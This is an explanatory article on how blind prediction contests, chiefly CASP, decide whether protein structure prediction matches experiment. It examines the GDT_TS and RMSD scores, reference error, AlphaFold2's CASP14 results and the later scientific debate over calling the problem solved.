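# How blind prediction contests decide that a scientific problem is solved

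## How blind prediction contests work

In a blind prediction contest, research groups predict the result of an experiment before it is published, and independent scientists then compare the predictions with the measurement. Structural biologists, who study the shapes of large biological molecules, have run such contests since 1994. In the early rounds, the judges mostly asked whether the computer methods were useful at all. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, who organise the oldest of the contests, write in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025) that the judges now mostly ask "how near we are to not needing experiments".

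No single authority decides whether a scientific problem is solved. Measuring a molecule's structure is slow and expensive, so a laboratory can save time and money by trusting a computed one, but if it does so too early it may base later work on misplaced atoms. The organisers of the oldest contest, CASP (2026), accept that many computed structures of single proteins have been competitive in accuracy with experiment since 2020. On the same page, they reject the claim that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, has solved the structures of RNA and DNA. Educators at the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of measured structures, are more cautious even about proteins. In RCSB PDB's *Computed Structure Models*, they advise readers to prefer a well-resolved measured structure wherever one exists, because about 95% of the archive's crystal structures are more accurate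 than the corresponding predictions. The two positions can both be right, because a prediction can be a little less accurate than a particular measurement and still fall within the range of accuracy that measurements achieve.

### Proteins and how experimenters measure them

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which a cell links together in a particular order called the protein's sequence. The sequence largely determines the shape the chain folds into, and that shape governs what the protein does. The chain has a repeating backbone, with a side chain sticking out at each amino acid. Biologists use "structure" to mean a list of coordinates for the atoms. Distances are usually given in angstroms (Å). An angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms sit about 1.5 Å apart.

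Most structures in the archive come from X-ray crystallography, one of three main methods that RCSB PDB's *Methods for Determining Structure* explains. The experimenter purifies the protein, grows a crystal from it and sends an intense X-ray beam through the crystal, which scatters the beam into a pattern of spots. The experimenter uses the spots to compute a map of where the electrons are, then fits atoms into the map. This works only because a crystal holds a great many molecules in the same orientation, so flexible parts of the protein appear blurred in the map or are missing from it.

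Crystallography has other sources of error, which Sarrau, Baillif and colleagues (2025) describe in *Exploration of questionable backbone conformations in crystallographic structure models*. Neighbouring molecules in the crystal press on one another and can bend a region out of its natural shape. People also sometimes misinterpret the maps. For example, the archive retired five entries for two transporter proteins because the models roughly resembled mirror images of the correct structures. Sarrau and colleagues also used a computer to relax 826 crystal structures without the crystal's constraints, and found that more than 18% of the amino acids changed their local backbone shape. These changes suggest possible errors but don't prove them, because the relaxation relies on an approximate model of the forces between atoms.

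In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), the experimenter freezes the molecules in a thin layer of ice, photographs many thousands of them with an electron beam and combines the views into a three-dimensional map. The experimenter then fits atoms into the map, much as in crystallography. The best maps now rival those from crystals, but maps of very large assemblies are often coarser, and the coarser the map, the more the experimenter has to infer. In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), the experimenter puts the dissolved protein in a strong magnetic field, probes it with radio waves and works out which atomic nuclei lie close together. The result is usually a set of slightly different structures that all fit the data and differ most where the data are sparse. NMR also works less well for large proteins, because their signals overlap.

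With all three methods, the raw data are seldom enough to place every atom. Experimenters fill the gaps with what they already know, such as the sequence and the normal lengths of chemical bonds, so a published structure is part observation and part modelling. The mix of methods matters to a contest because, as Kryshtafovych and colleagues report, predictions almost always agree less well with NMR structures, for reasons that nobody fully understands. Of the 101 targets in CASP's 2024 round, 48 came from crystallography, 49 from cryo-EM and only two from NMR.

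### The three contests and their rules

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run every two years since 1994. It tests predictions of protein structure and, more recently, of RNA and of drug-like molecules bound to proteins. By CASP's count, its first sixteen rounds used 1,300 targets.

CAPRI, inspired by CASP, began in 2001 and tests predictions of how proteins fit together in a complex. Suitable complexes are scarce, so its organisers open a round whenever an experimenter offers one.

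CASMI, the Critical Assessment of Small Molecule Identification, followed in 2012. Its founders, Schymanski and Neumann, gave participants mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule and its fragments, and asked them to name the molecule (*CASMI*, 2013).

A CASP round begins with experimenters who have measured a structure but not yet published it, or are about to measure one. Each structure is called a target, and the measurement that assessors score predictions against is called the reference. CASP's *Target Submission Instructions* ask experimenters to withhold the structure for at least four weeks and to release nothing before predictions close, not even a picture on a web page or a conference abstract. Experimenters can also mark a structure as a CASP target when they deposit it in the PDB, which then holds it for eight weeks. The secrecy matters because a researcher who knows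 the true shape can keep adjusting a program until its output matches, quite possibly without meaning to cheat, and the resulting score is a poor guide to how well the program will do on the next protein. According to a text from the GoldLab Foundation, CASP assumes that a method can be judged only on models produced without knowledge of the answers.

The organisers then release the sequences. CASP's *Questions and Answers* puts the 2026 round at 50 to 100 targets over about thirteen weeks. The organisers choose the targets and decide which go to every group and which go only to fully automatic servers. This stops a group from building its reputation on favourable cases, as it could when it picked the test proteins for its own publication. The targets are still not a random sample of nature, because they depend on what experimenters happen to be measuring, and for 2026 CASP sought out the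 kinds of molecule on which current methods fail. An average score from such a round therefore does not show how well a method performs on proteins in general.

Teams must submit predictions within a fixed time, usually two weeks for groups that use human judgement and 72 hours for servers. A team may normally submit up to five models per target, which limits how far it can hedge. The deadline has to hold even when the organisers make a mistake. In CASMI's first round, the organisers discovered a calibration problem in three of the challenges after submissions had closed. They let participants submit again, but did not count the new entries when deciding who had won because the solutions were already public.

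Independent scientists, called assessors, then score the predictions. CASP bars them from competing in the part they judge and forbids participants to contact them directly. CAPRI also hides the participants' names from them. These rules guard against self-assessment, which is harder to avoid in a small field. In CASMI's first contest, the two organisers entered results from their own methods and supplied three of the six sets of entries for identifying molecular structures; they labelled these "internal". At CASP, a central office computes much of the numerical scoring. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* reports that the office extended this work to the newer categories that year so that assessors could concentrate on analysis. Assessors may still add measures they think appropriate. Where possible, CASP also applies the previous round's criteria, so that readers can see how much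 of a change in results comes from the new criteria.

Finally, the organisers publish all the predictions with their scores, including the failures, and the groups meet to discuss them. A group that has not described its method cannot give a talk. The 2026 meeting took place in Rome at the end of November. 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places. Such rankings compare the groups with one another, but do not show whether even the best predictions were close enough to the measurements to replace them.

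### Reference error and the ceiling

To judge closeness, an assessor needs a measure of distance between two structures. The most common is the root-mean-square deviation, or RMSD. A program lays one structure over the other so that they match as well as possible, measures the distance d between each pair of corresponding atoms, and computes

RMSD = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N]

where N is the number of pairs. Many comparisons use only one backbone atom per amino acid, the alpha carbon. Because the formula squares the distances, a few bad misses dominate it. If 95 atoms out of 100 lie 0.5 Å from their proper places and five lie 10 Å away, the RMSD is about 2.3 Å, although most of the model is excellent. CASP's assessors have long favoured another score, GDT_TS, partly because it tolerates such stray segments, as *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models*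 explains.

Every such score counts any difference from the reference as an error in the prediction. Reference error is the amount by which the reference may be wrong, and it limits what any score can reveal. Even a perfect predictor would disagree slightly with a flawed reference, and the best score it could expect is the ceiling. With RMSD, where smaller is better, the ceiling is the lowest attainable distance.

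Suppose two laboratories measure the same protein and get structures, A and B, that differ by 0.5 Å. A contest uses A as its reference, and a computed model also differs from A by 0.5 Å. If the second laboratory had entered B as a prediction, it would have received the same score as the model, so the score doesn't show that the model is worse than experiment.

Nobody can yet call the model equal to a measurement either, because the model and B may deviate from A in opposite directions and lie as much as 1 Å apart. If A and B scatter independently around the true structure, each with the same typical error e, then 0.5² = e² + e², which makes e about 0.35 Å. Even a perfect model would then differ from A by about 0.35 Å, so that is the best score to expect. The model at 0.5 Å would have an error of its own of about 0.35 Å, the same as a measurement's, while a model at 1 Å would have one of about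 0.94 Å. But the errors may not be independent. Two crystals can distort a protein in the same way, and a program that has learned from crystal structures may reproduce those distortions. Shared errors cancel out of the comparison, so both the measurement and the model look more accurate than they are.

The problem also occurs outside biology. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues, 2026) discusses programs that learn the forces between atoms from quantum-mechanical calculations. In demanding simulations, these programs' results are often closer to the reference calculation than the reference calculation is to experiment. In those cases, further progress depends as much on better reference data as on better learning.

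Experimental uncertainty limits how closely a prediction can agree with experiment. Researchers have to establish this limit separately for each kind of target, and often nobody has. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think most predictions for single proteins are now about at the limit, but they have no data on the limit for protein complexes.

### Three ways to justify a threshold

A threshold is the score at which a prediction counts as a success. One way to justify it is to ask how well repeated measurements agree. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, measured this agreement using 926 pairs of high-resolution crystal structures in which the protein was identical but the molecules packed differently. The median RMSD within a pair was 0.6 Å. Predictions by AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program, differed from measured structures by a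 median of 1.0 Å. By this comparison, the typical prediction was less accurate than a repeated experiment. However, the two medians come from different sets of proteins, and the 215 structures used to test AlphaFold had been relatively hard to determine, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Terwilliger and colleagues also compared the predictions with the raw data. For 102 of the proteins, they computed electron density maps without using the published structures, so the maps were not biased towards those structures. The published structures fitted the maps far better than the predictions did, with a mean correlation of 0.86 against 0.56. This is stronger evidence than any distance between a prediction and a published structure, because it shows which of the two is wrong.

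Repeated measurements agree better for some proteins than for others. *A comparison of X-ray and calculated structures of the enzyme MTH1* reports a difference of 0.72 Å between two copies of the same molecule in one crystal. *Unique SMYD5 Structure Revealed by AlphaFold Correlates with Its Functional Divergence* reports that for two human proteins with more than twenty crystal structures each, AlphaFold's predictions differed from the crystal structures no more than those structures differed from one another. *Crystal structure of domain of unknown function 507 (DUF507)* describes two crystal forms of a bacterial protein that differ by 2.4 Å, mainly because one arm of the molecule swings round. The AlphaFold model differs from the first form by 1.2 Å and from the second by 2.8 Å, so a contest would have rated the same prediction good if it used the first form as its reference and mediocre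 if it used the second. Some of what counts as reference error is therefore real movement, which a single reference structure cannot represent.

A threshold can also be based on what a particular task requires. Crystallographers often need an approximate model of a protein to turn their X-ray spots into a map, and using a model this way is called molecular replacement. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, it typically works if the model is within 1.5 Å RMSD of the real structure. In a test on 215 proteins, AlphaFold's models were good enough in 208 cases. This standard is demanding and practical, but it applies only to that task. Terwilliger and colleagues point out that a median error of 1.1 Å hardly matters to someone comparing distantly related proteins, whose structures differ by 2 to 3 Å anyway. The same error could mislead someone studying how a drug molecule sits in its pocket.

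The remaining basis is convention, where the people in a field agree on a number and keep to it. CAPRI's organisers, for example, worked closely with participants to set their criteria. Conventions make rounds comparable over the years. Channing and Ghosh (2025) credit CASP's clear problem and consistent evaluation with mobilising a whole research community in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*. An agreed number can support a claim that methods have improved since the last round, but it supports a claim that they match experiment only if somebody has also checked the number against repeated measurements.

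## CASP14: the score that stood for experimental accuracy

On 30 November 2020, CASP's organisers announced that a computer program could work out the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. The program, DeepMind's AlphaFold2, had finished far ahead of every other entrant in CASP14, the contest's fourteenth round. The organisers gave their evidence in a footnote to their press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020). AlphaFold2 had scored above 90 out of 100 on about two-thirds of the targets. They explained that above 90, the remaining differences between prediction and experiment were of the size they would expect from experimental errors and from small regions that can settle into more than one shape, but they did not say how anyone had measured that size.

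### How GDT_TS works

CASP's main score, GDT_TS (short for global distance test, total score), measures how much of a model's backbone lies close to the reference. A program looks for the way of laying the model over the reference that brings the largest possible percentage of the alpha carbons within 1 Å of their proper places. It then repeats the search for 2, 4 and 8 Å, and may choose a different superposition each time. The score is the average of the four percentages:

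GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Suppose the program places 72% of the atoms within 1 Å, 93% within 2 Å, and all of them within 4 Å and 8 Å. The score is (72 + 93 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 91.25. This model passes the threshold of 90 even though 28% of its backbone positions are off by more than 1 Å.

A few large misses lower the score only slightly. The earlier model with five stray atoms out of 100, which had an RMSD of about 2.3 Å, gets a GDT_TS of 95. Very small misses don't lower the score at all, so a model in which every alpha carbon is 0.9 Å out gets 100, the same as a perfect one. Side chains don't count. These properties suited a contest in which most models were mediocre and the assessors mainly wanted to know which parts were roughly right. They are less suited to comparing models with experiment, where the differences that matter are often smaller than 1 Å.

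By 2020 the best models were good enough for RMSD to be informative again. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' overview of the round, roughly equates a GDT_TS of 90 with an RMSD of about 1.5 Å, and a score of 80 with about 2.5 Å, when the calculation includes every amino acid.

### From a landmark of 50 to a threshold of 90

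For most of CASP's history, the interesting threshold was much lower, at a score of about 50. Above that, a model usually has the correct fold, meaning the chain takes the right overall course through space even if many details are wrong. This threshold is a rule of thumb, and people place it differently. Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a blog post by a doctoral student who attended the conference, gives a figure of about 60 for a correct fold and notes that side chains start to look right above 80.

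To track progress, the organisers plot the best model's score for each target in a round against the target's difficulty, which depends on how closely it resembles proteins whose structures are already known. They draw a trend line through each round's points. In the early rounds, the line started high for easy targets, where modellers could adapt a template, and fell steeply towards targets with no recognisable relatives among the known structures.

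Scores on the hardest proteins began to rise when programs got better at working out which amino acids touch each other in the folded protein. The programs compare a protein's sequence with the sequences of its relatives in other species. If two positions tend to mutate together, they are probably neighbours, because a change in one has to be offset by a change in the other. For about 14 years these methods hardly improved, and only around 20% of the best groups' most confident predictions of long-range contacts were correct. The figure rose to just under 50% in 2016 and to about 70% in 2018, when groups applied deep learning.

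In that 2018 round, CASP13, the trend line stayed above 60 even for the hardest targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues later described this as solving the problem, as classically defined, for most targets. By the landmark of 50, the organisers could have declared success two years before they did. In 2020 they announced success at a harder task, matching the accuracy of experiments, which required a different threshold.

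Kryshtafovych and colleagues explain that even an excellent model is very unlikely to score 100, because of errors and artefacts in the reference structure. On the same graph, the trend lines from earlier rounds reached about 90 at the vertical axis, where targets were easiest. The organisers took this to be roughly the highest score that experimental error allows, and treated any model above it as competitive with experiment in backbone accuracy.

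This inference assumes, without showing it, that modellers had already done as well on the easiest targets as the references permitted. They built those models largely from templates, which are different proteins from the targets. Their scores might have stopped at 90 because the references were imperfect, or because nobody knew how to correct the last differences between the template and the target. A trend line cannot distinguish between these explanations. Comparing repeated measurements of the same protein could have done so, but the derivation did not use any.

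CASP14's results suggest that the methods caused at least part of the shortfall in earlier rounds. The new trend line starts at about 95, and the best score for each of the easiest targets was at least 90, with many above 95. Such scores should have been rare if 90 had been the ceiling. A program may have exceeded a true ceiling by learning to reproduce distortions that crystal structures share, and the graph favours lucky matches because it uses the best of many models for each target. The simpler explanation is that modelling error accounted for about half of the ten points missing in earlier rounds. A score of 90 was therefore too low a bar for equality with experiment on easy targets, though it may have been too high for targets with poor experimental data.

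### AlphaFold2's results

The round took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, between May and September 2020, and drew 97 research groups and more than 67,000 predictions. Experimenters supplied structures of 52 proteins and complexes in time: 42 from crystallography, seven from cryo-EM and three from NMR. The organisers divided these into 96 evaluation units, each a whole protein or a compact part of one, called a domain.

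AlphaFold2 scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the units. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives its average as 88. The most striking change was for the hardest targets, where the trend line now ended at about 85. Among targets with no recognisable relatives of known structure, about 30% of the best models scored above 90 and 75% scored at least 80. Another group beat AlphaFold2 on only four targets.

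Easy targets cannot explain this. The Oxford post reports that, judged by the templates available, the targets were the hardest CASP had ever used. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* adds that a newly solved structure picked at random would on average be easier to predict than most CASP targets. Other groups had improved too, and *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14* (Pereira, Simpkin and colleagues, 2021) found that the second-best method of 2020 outperformed the best method of 2018. Before the round, CASP had reserved its "high accuracy" category for targets on which most models were good enough for detailed analysis, but the assessors ended up applying it to every target.

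The organisers' press release gave the two-thirds figure as a share of proteins, but the overview counts 96 units, and many proteins contributed more than one. Scoring domains separately is sensible when a flexible link joins them, but it hides mistakes in how they are arranged. Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues (2021), in *Computational models in the service of X-ray and cryo-EM structure determination*, describe such a case in the viral protein gp226. AlphaFold2 predicted the folds of both domains correctly but got the link between them wrong, so the model of the whole protein was wrong.

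The choice of measure also affects how impressive the result looks. According to the Oxford post, which used data from CASP's website, only 36% of AlphaFold2's top-ranked models had an RMSD below 2 Å, and the average was 3.8 Å. These figures are hard to reconcile with two-thirds of units scoring above 90, which should mean an RMSD below about 1.5 Å. They differ probably because stray segments raise RMSD sharply and because the two counts cover different sets of models. A reader who saw only the RMSD figures would probably not have concluded that the models matched experiment.

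### Comparing the models with repeated measurements

The threshold was fairly generous. A model that only just reaches 90 differs from its reference by about 1.5 Å, more than twice the 0.6 Å that Terwilliger and colleagues found between pairs of crystal structures of the same protein. Loose ends of the chain probably account for part of the gap, because the organisers' conversion includes every amino acid.

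A group of crystallographers based a CASP14 score on repeated experiments. In *Assessing the utility of CASP14 models for molecular replacement*, Millán, Keegan and colleagues (2021) reasoned that the best model anyone could hope for is a high-resolution structure of the same protein in a different crystal form. They estimated from earlier comparisons that such a structure would differ from the reference by about 0.4 Å. They then calculated how strong a signal each CASP model should give in molecular replacement, and divided it by the signal expected from a complete model with an error of 0.4 Å. A model as good as a careful repeat of the experiment scores 1 on this scale.

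The highest score for any target was 0.648, for an AlphaFold2 model of a protein with only a remote relative in the archive. The score drops steeply as errors grow, so a model with small errors can still score well below 1. If this model's errors had the same typical size throughout, the formula that Millán and colleagues used implies an error of a little over 0.5 Å. The test is also demanding because it takes side chains into account, and many real second measurements would score below 1 too. Still, no model in CASP14, even among those that scored above 90 on GDT_TS, equalled a good second crystal structure by this standard.

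### Deciding whether the model or the experiment was wrong

About a third of the units scored below 90. The organisers argued that some of these low scores reflected problems with the references. They wrote that in earlier rounds it had nearly always been safe to blame the model for a disagreement, but that it no longer was.

Their first piece of evidence was that the models' agreement with experiment tracked the quality of the experimental data. The resolution of a map is the size of the finest detail it shows, so a smaller number means a sharper map. The best models agreed most closely with high-resolution crystal structures, less closely with low-resolution ones, and least of all with cryo-EM structures. Errors in the reference structures would produce this pattern, but hard targets also tend to have poor data. In the easiest class, 90% of the targets came from higher-resolution crystallography,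 while most of the hardest came from low-resolution crystals, cryo-EM or NMR. Kryshtafovych and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the drop in agreement is due to the prediction method and how much to the experiments.

Cryo-EM adds a further complication because experimenters often use it for large assemblies. One of the worst scores in the round was for a subunit of the bacterial flagellum, in which 52 copies of the protein interlock and part of each copy tucks into its neighbour. Participants were given only the sequence of a single chain, not how the copies fit together. The prediction and the cryo-EM structure could both be correct, because they described the protein in different surroundings. Millán and colleagues noticed the same pattern in their own scores, where the targets on which AlphaFold2 did unexpectedly badly were all parts of larger assemblies.

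A better way to settle a disagreement is to check the raw data. Cragnolini, Kryshtafovych and Topf (2021) did this in *Cryo‐EM targets in CASP14*, adjusting the most accurate models of the seven cryo-EM targets to fit the experimental maps. The adjusted models were close to the reference structures, and some regions fitted the map better than the reference did. The regions that fitted worst were mostly ones where the reference also fitted poorly. Because the researchers used the map to adjust the models, the results show that the references could be improved, but not that the blind predictions were better than them.

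#### The NMR targets

Huang and colleagues tested all the models for the three NMR targets against the original signals, each of which indicates that two hydrogen atoms are close together. Their score is 0 for a randomly flexing chain and 1 for the best fit the data allow. Accurate individual structures generally score above 0.60. Because the score does not depend on the published coordinates, it can show that a reference structure is wrong.

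On target T1055, AlphaFold2 had a GDT_TS of about 90. Its best model fitted the NMR signals slightly better than the experimenters' own structure did (0.63 against 0.58). The two structures were nearly identical, so the prediction matched the measurement, at least by the standards of NMR.

For T1027, a light-producing enzyme from a marine animal, AlphaFold2's GDT_TS was 67. Its models, by contrast, fitted the signals worse than the experimental structures did, scoring 0.58 at best against 0.64 to 0.68. The main difference was in a pocket at the core of the protein. In the experimental structure, a coil from the start of the chain fills this pocket, but AlphaFold2 put a coil from the other end there. The protein is unusually mobile, and a few signals make sense only with AlphaFold2's arrangement, so Huang and colleagues suggest that a small share of the molecules may adopt it. They present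 this as a hypothesis to test. Until someone confirms it, the low score is best read as a sign that the prediction was mostly wrong.

T1029, a bacterial protein involved in forming biofilms, had the lowest GDT_TS of the three, at 47, because the reference structure was inaccurate. That published structure scored only 0.19 to 0.27 against the signals, and more than half of all the models submitted to CASP14 scored higher. The researchers went back to the spectra and recovered many signals that the original analysis had left out because they were ambiguous. They used AlphaFold2's models to help work out which atoms had produced which signals, then calculated a new structure. It scored 0.66 to 0.69, and AlphaFold2's GDT_TS against it was about 90.

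The rise to 90 is not independent evidence of AlphaFold2's accuracy, because AlphaFold2 helped to produce the new reference. Two other findings are more convincing. First, before anyone revised the data, other groups' predictions had also fit it better than the published structure did, and the best fit came from another group. Second, the experimenters had used measurements of the directions of certain chemical bonds to build their original structure. AlphaFold2 was not given these measurements, yet its models agreed with one set of them better than the original structure did.

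The three targets show why a GDT_TS below 90 is hard to interpret by itself. The scores of 67 and 47 both looked like failures, but the prediction that scored 47 turned out to be the better one.

#### Crystal contacts

Daniel Rigden, who assessed attempts to refine existing models, checked whether crystal packing explained some of the disagreements. He looked at seven targets in which the best model differed from the crystal structure only in small regions. He found that 64 of the 105 amino acids in those regions were close to a contact with a neighbouring molecule. Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude that the model is probably closer than the crystal structure to the protein's natural shape in those places.

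That conclusion is plausible, but the count alone gives it modest support. Much of a protein's surface can lie near a neighbouring molecule in a tightly packed crystal, and the overview does not say what proportion of the amino acids that the models got right were also near one. If that proportion were also around 60%, the contacts would not explain the discrepancies. The other 41 amino acids need a different explanation in any case.

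A second crystal structure of the same protein is a more direct test. AlphaFold2's model of ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, matched the reference well except for a loop of about 30 amino acids, which the Oxford post at first counted as an error. Ten days after the conference began, the post's author added that another research group's structure showed the loop in a shape much closer to the prediction. The two experiments disagreed about the loop, and the contest had happened to use the structure less like the prediction.

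#### Structures solved and corrected with the models

For seven of the targets without a reference structure, experimenters had collected data but could not work out the structure. After seeing how well AlphaFold2 had done on other targets, the organisers sent them its models. The experimenters used them to solve four of the structures, three by molecular replacement and one from a cryo-EM map. The data for the other three seem to have been too poor.

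FoxB, a membrane protein that helps a bacterium take up iron, shows how much difference the accuracy made. Henning Tidow's group had been stuck for a year with 60 to 70% of the backbone built. They tried more than 30 models from CASP's automatic servers, many of which had the right fold, but none worked. AlphaFold2's model gave a clear solution and differed from the finished structure by about 1 Å.

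These cases also addressed a suspicion of cheating. John Moult, who chairs CASP, opened the conference with the slides *Advancing solutions to the Protein Folding Problem* (2020). He quoted the assessor Nick Grishin, who had reacted to the scores by saying that either this group was close to solving the folding problem "or they cheated somehow". Leaked answers could explain a high score on a target whose structure somebody already had, but not good models of proteins for which nobody yet had a complete structure.

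Millán and colleagues report that AlphaFold2's models were good enough to solve 31 of the round's 34 crystal structures for which crystallographers had X-ray data. This is very strong evidence that the models are useful, but a model can be much less accurate than an experiment and still be useful for this purpose. A template that shares 30% of its sequence with the target is often sufficient, and such a template would score about 0.1 on the scale where a repeated experiment scores 1.

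AlphaFold2's model also exposed a mistake in a structure that experimenters thought they had finished. Osnat Herzberg's group had determined part of a protein from the tail of a virus that infects bacteria. The amino acid proline can join the chain in two ways, called cis and trans, and the cis form is rare. The group had assigned the cis form to one proline when it belonged to another, three places further along, as the model correctly showed. Correcting this moved 20 amino acids two places along the chain and removed a patch of electron density that the old structure could not explain. This agreement with the experimental data leaves little doubt that the prediction was right. *Using deep-learning predictions reveals a large number of register errors* later applied predictions to the public archive to find other structures in which the sequence had slipped along the chain.

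Such cases do not show that models are usually better than measurements. *High Accuracy Assessment in CASP14* (Lupas, Pereira and Hartmann, 2020) tested this by comparing how typical the local backbone geometry was in each model and in its target. Most models had less typical geometry than their targets, although for a few targets the models were consistently better. The comparison covers all the groups, so it is weak evidence about AlphaFold2 in particular. Typical geometry also does not guarantee accuracy, since the faulty reference for T1029 had passed the standard geometry checks.

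Researchers also looked hardest for errors in the reference structures where scores were low. This was reasonable, but it meant that most corrections could only improve AlphaFold2's results. Fewer people had a reason to check whether a high score came partly from an error shared by the model and the crystal structure.

### What the organisers declared

The press release's headline called AlphaFold2 a "solution to a 50-year-old science challenge". Further down, the release claimed only that the program could determine the shapes of "many proteins". Andriy Kryshtafovych, one of the organisers, said the problem had been "largely solved for single proteins". The footnote, which was not on the first page, gave the threshold, reported that about two-thirds of the targets had scored above it, and warned that complexes remained a "next frontier".

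In the overview, published the following year, the organisers wrote that the problem of computing structures to atomic accuracy from sequence "is solved, at least for single, ordered, proteins". They had dropped the word "largely" and added "ordered". An ordered protein settles into a definite shape, and many proteins have stretches that do not. The later wording is therefore firmer but covers fewer proteins. This makes some sense, because by then the organisers had the NMR analysis, the solved crystal structures and the corrected proline as well as the score, and could argue that many of the targets below 90 were not really failures.

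The overview is inconsistent, however, because the organisers elsewhere call AlphaFold2 "an almost complete solution" and describe its models as "competitive in accuracy with the best experimental results". The evidence does not support the second phrase. The benchmark score of 90 was based on the performance of older methods, not on the best experiments. When Millán and colleagues compared the models with what a very good repeat experiment would achieve, even the top model fell short. The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that for most single proteins with a definite shape, AlphaFold2 got the backbone about as close to the reference as an ordinary experiment might, and close enough to help solve new structures.

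Moult's last slide was headed "Not an end, but a Beginning", and listed protein complexes, movement and the binding of drug-like molecules among the problems still open. In the overview's abstract, the organisers called the problem they considered solved "the classical protein folding problem". That name caused more argument, with some scientists objecting that a program can predict a protein's final shape without explaining how the chain folds into it.

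## The dispute over whether protein folding was solved

Structural biologists began arguing about the word "solved" within days of the CASP14 announcement. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had worked on structure prediction for over a decade, wrote in his blog post *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that he sensed most people at the conference agreed with the organisers, but that opinion seemed more mixed in more distant fields.

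The argument was still going two years later. In December 2022, Agard, Bowman and colleagues published *Solution of the protein structure prediction problem at last*. That same month, two dozen other scientists described a mechanistic understanding of folding as "perhaps the most significant unsolved problem at the chemistry–biology interface" (Chen, Hassan and colleagues, *Protein folds vs. protein folding*). These statements are compatible because the first is about predicting a protein's structure and the second is about explaining how it folds. Much of the dispute similarly involved claims about different problems, so it helps to identify what each critic was denying.

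### Precision

Stephen Curry, a structural biologist, thought the predictions were not precise enough. In a post on Occam's Typewriter (2020), he noted that DeepMind reported a typical RMSD of 1.6 Å, about the length of a chemical bond. He argued that understanding a protein's chemistry, or designing a drug to fit it, requires atomic positions that can be trusted to within about 0.3 Å. DeepMind did not make clear in its announcement whether the 1.6 Å covered every atom or only the backbone. AlQuraishi, who had seen the full results, gave medians of 1.6 Å for alpha carbons and 2.1 Å for all atoms, which put AlphaFold2 further from Curry's standard than DeepMind's figure did.

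Curry told a commenter that 0.3 Å was an average for a typical high-resolution crystal structure, and that surface loops could be much worse. Terwilliger and colleagues later measured something similar in pairs of crystal structures of the same protein. Matching alpha carbons lay a median of 0.3 Å apart, so half differed by more. A 0.3 Å standard is fair for a typical atom, but even a repeated experiment would not meet it if it applied to every atom.

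AlQuraishi did not dispute the numbers, but he thought critics were wrong to demand an accuracy of 0.2 Å, because many biological questions need only 3 or 4 Å. He agreed that drug discovery often needs better than 1 Å and that AlphaFold2 could not provide it. He and Curry therefore largely agreed about what AlphaFold2 could do, but disagreed about whether drug design was the right test of a solution.

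In *DeepMind and CASP14* (2020), the crystallographer John Helliwell objected that a protein's fold, the path traced by its alpha carbons, is different from its structure, the position of every atom. GDT_TS measures only the alpha carbons, so a high score is good evidence about the fold but much weaker evidence about the structure. Since 1999, crystallographers have had a formula for estimating how precisely an experiment has located the atoms. Helliwell wanted predictions to be scrutinized in the same way, case by case and atom by atom.

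Four senior structural biologists, Moore, Hendrickson and colleagues (2022), put AlphaFold2's average error at about 1 Å in a letter to *Science*, *The protein-folding problem: Not yet solved*. They wrote that an experimenter would make errors that large only with a very blurred map, at a resolution of about 4 Å or worse. Their figure is lower than AlQuraishi's 1.6 Å, probably because it leaves out the worst-fitting part of each model. In a larger test that DeepMind ran on recent structures, ignoring the largest 5% of the differences cut the median error from 2.3 to 1.5 Å.

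Helliwell (2022) tested the 4 Å claim within two weeks, in *The protein folding problem is solved. But the debate continues*. He took AlphaFold's model of a human enzyme and used a program to adjust its atoms to fit 2 Å X-ray data from the sheep version, a process called refinement. The R factor, which measures the mismatch between the diffraction calculated from a model and the diffraction observed, settled at 21%, which is typical at that resolution. The map also clearly showed a sulphate ion and water molecules that the prediction had not included. This makes the prediction a good starting point for work at 2 Å, but it does not refute Moore and colleagues, who were writing about unrefined predictions. The test was also not blind, because the sheep structure had been public since 1995.

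### Knowing which predictions to trust

Curry also complained that AlphaFold2 was unreliable, asking, "Would you buy a satnav that was only 67% accurate?" About a third of its predictions had missed the threshold, and DeepMind did not know which ones until the assessors compared them with the experimental results.

The comparison was unfair in one respect, because a prediction below the threshold of 90 was not necessarily bad. By AlQuraishi's count, only five of AlphaFold2's 93 predictions scored below 70, two for NMR structures and three for parts of complexes.

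On 12 December 2020, Curry withdrew the satnav line, explaining that GDT_TS broadly tracks how closely a prediction matches the experimental structure. That is true, but it does not answer his complaint. Calculating GDT_TS requires the experimental structure, so a biologist who has only a prediction cannot know its score. Helliwell made this point by imagining that Google sent him a predicted structure with an estimated score. He noted that nobody had yet worked out how to estimate the score without an experiment.

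CASP requires every model to include an estimate of the error at each atom. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that in CASP14, AlphaFold2's estimates for its alpha carbons scored 0.91 on average, out of a maximum of 1. Some of the less accurate estimates were for targets with doubtful experimental structures, including NMR structures, so errors in those structures may explain part of the shortfall.

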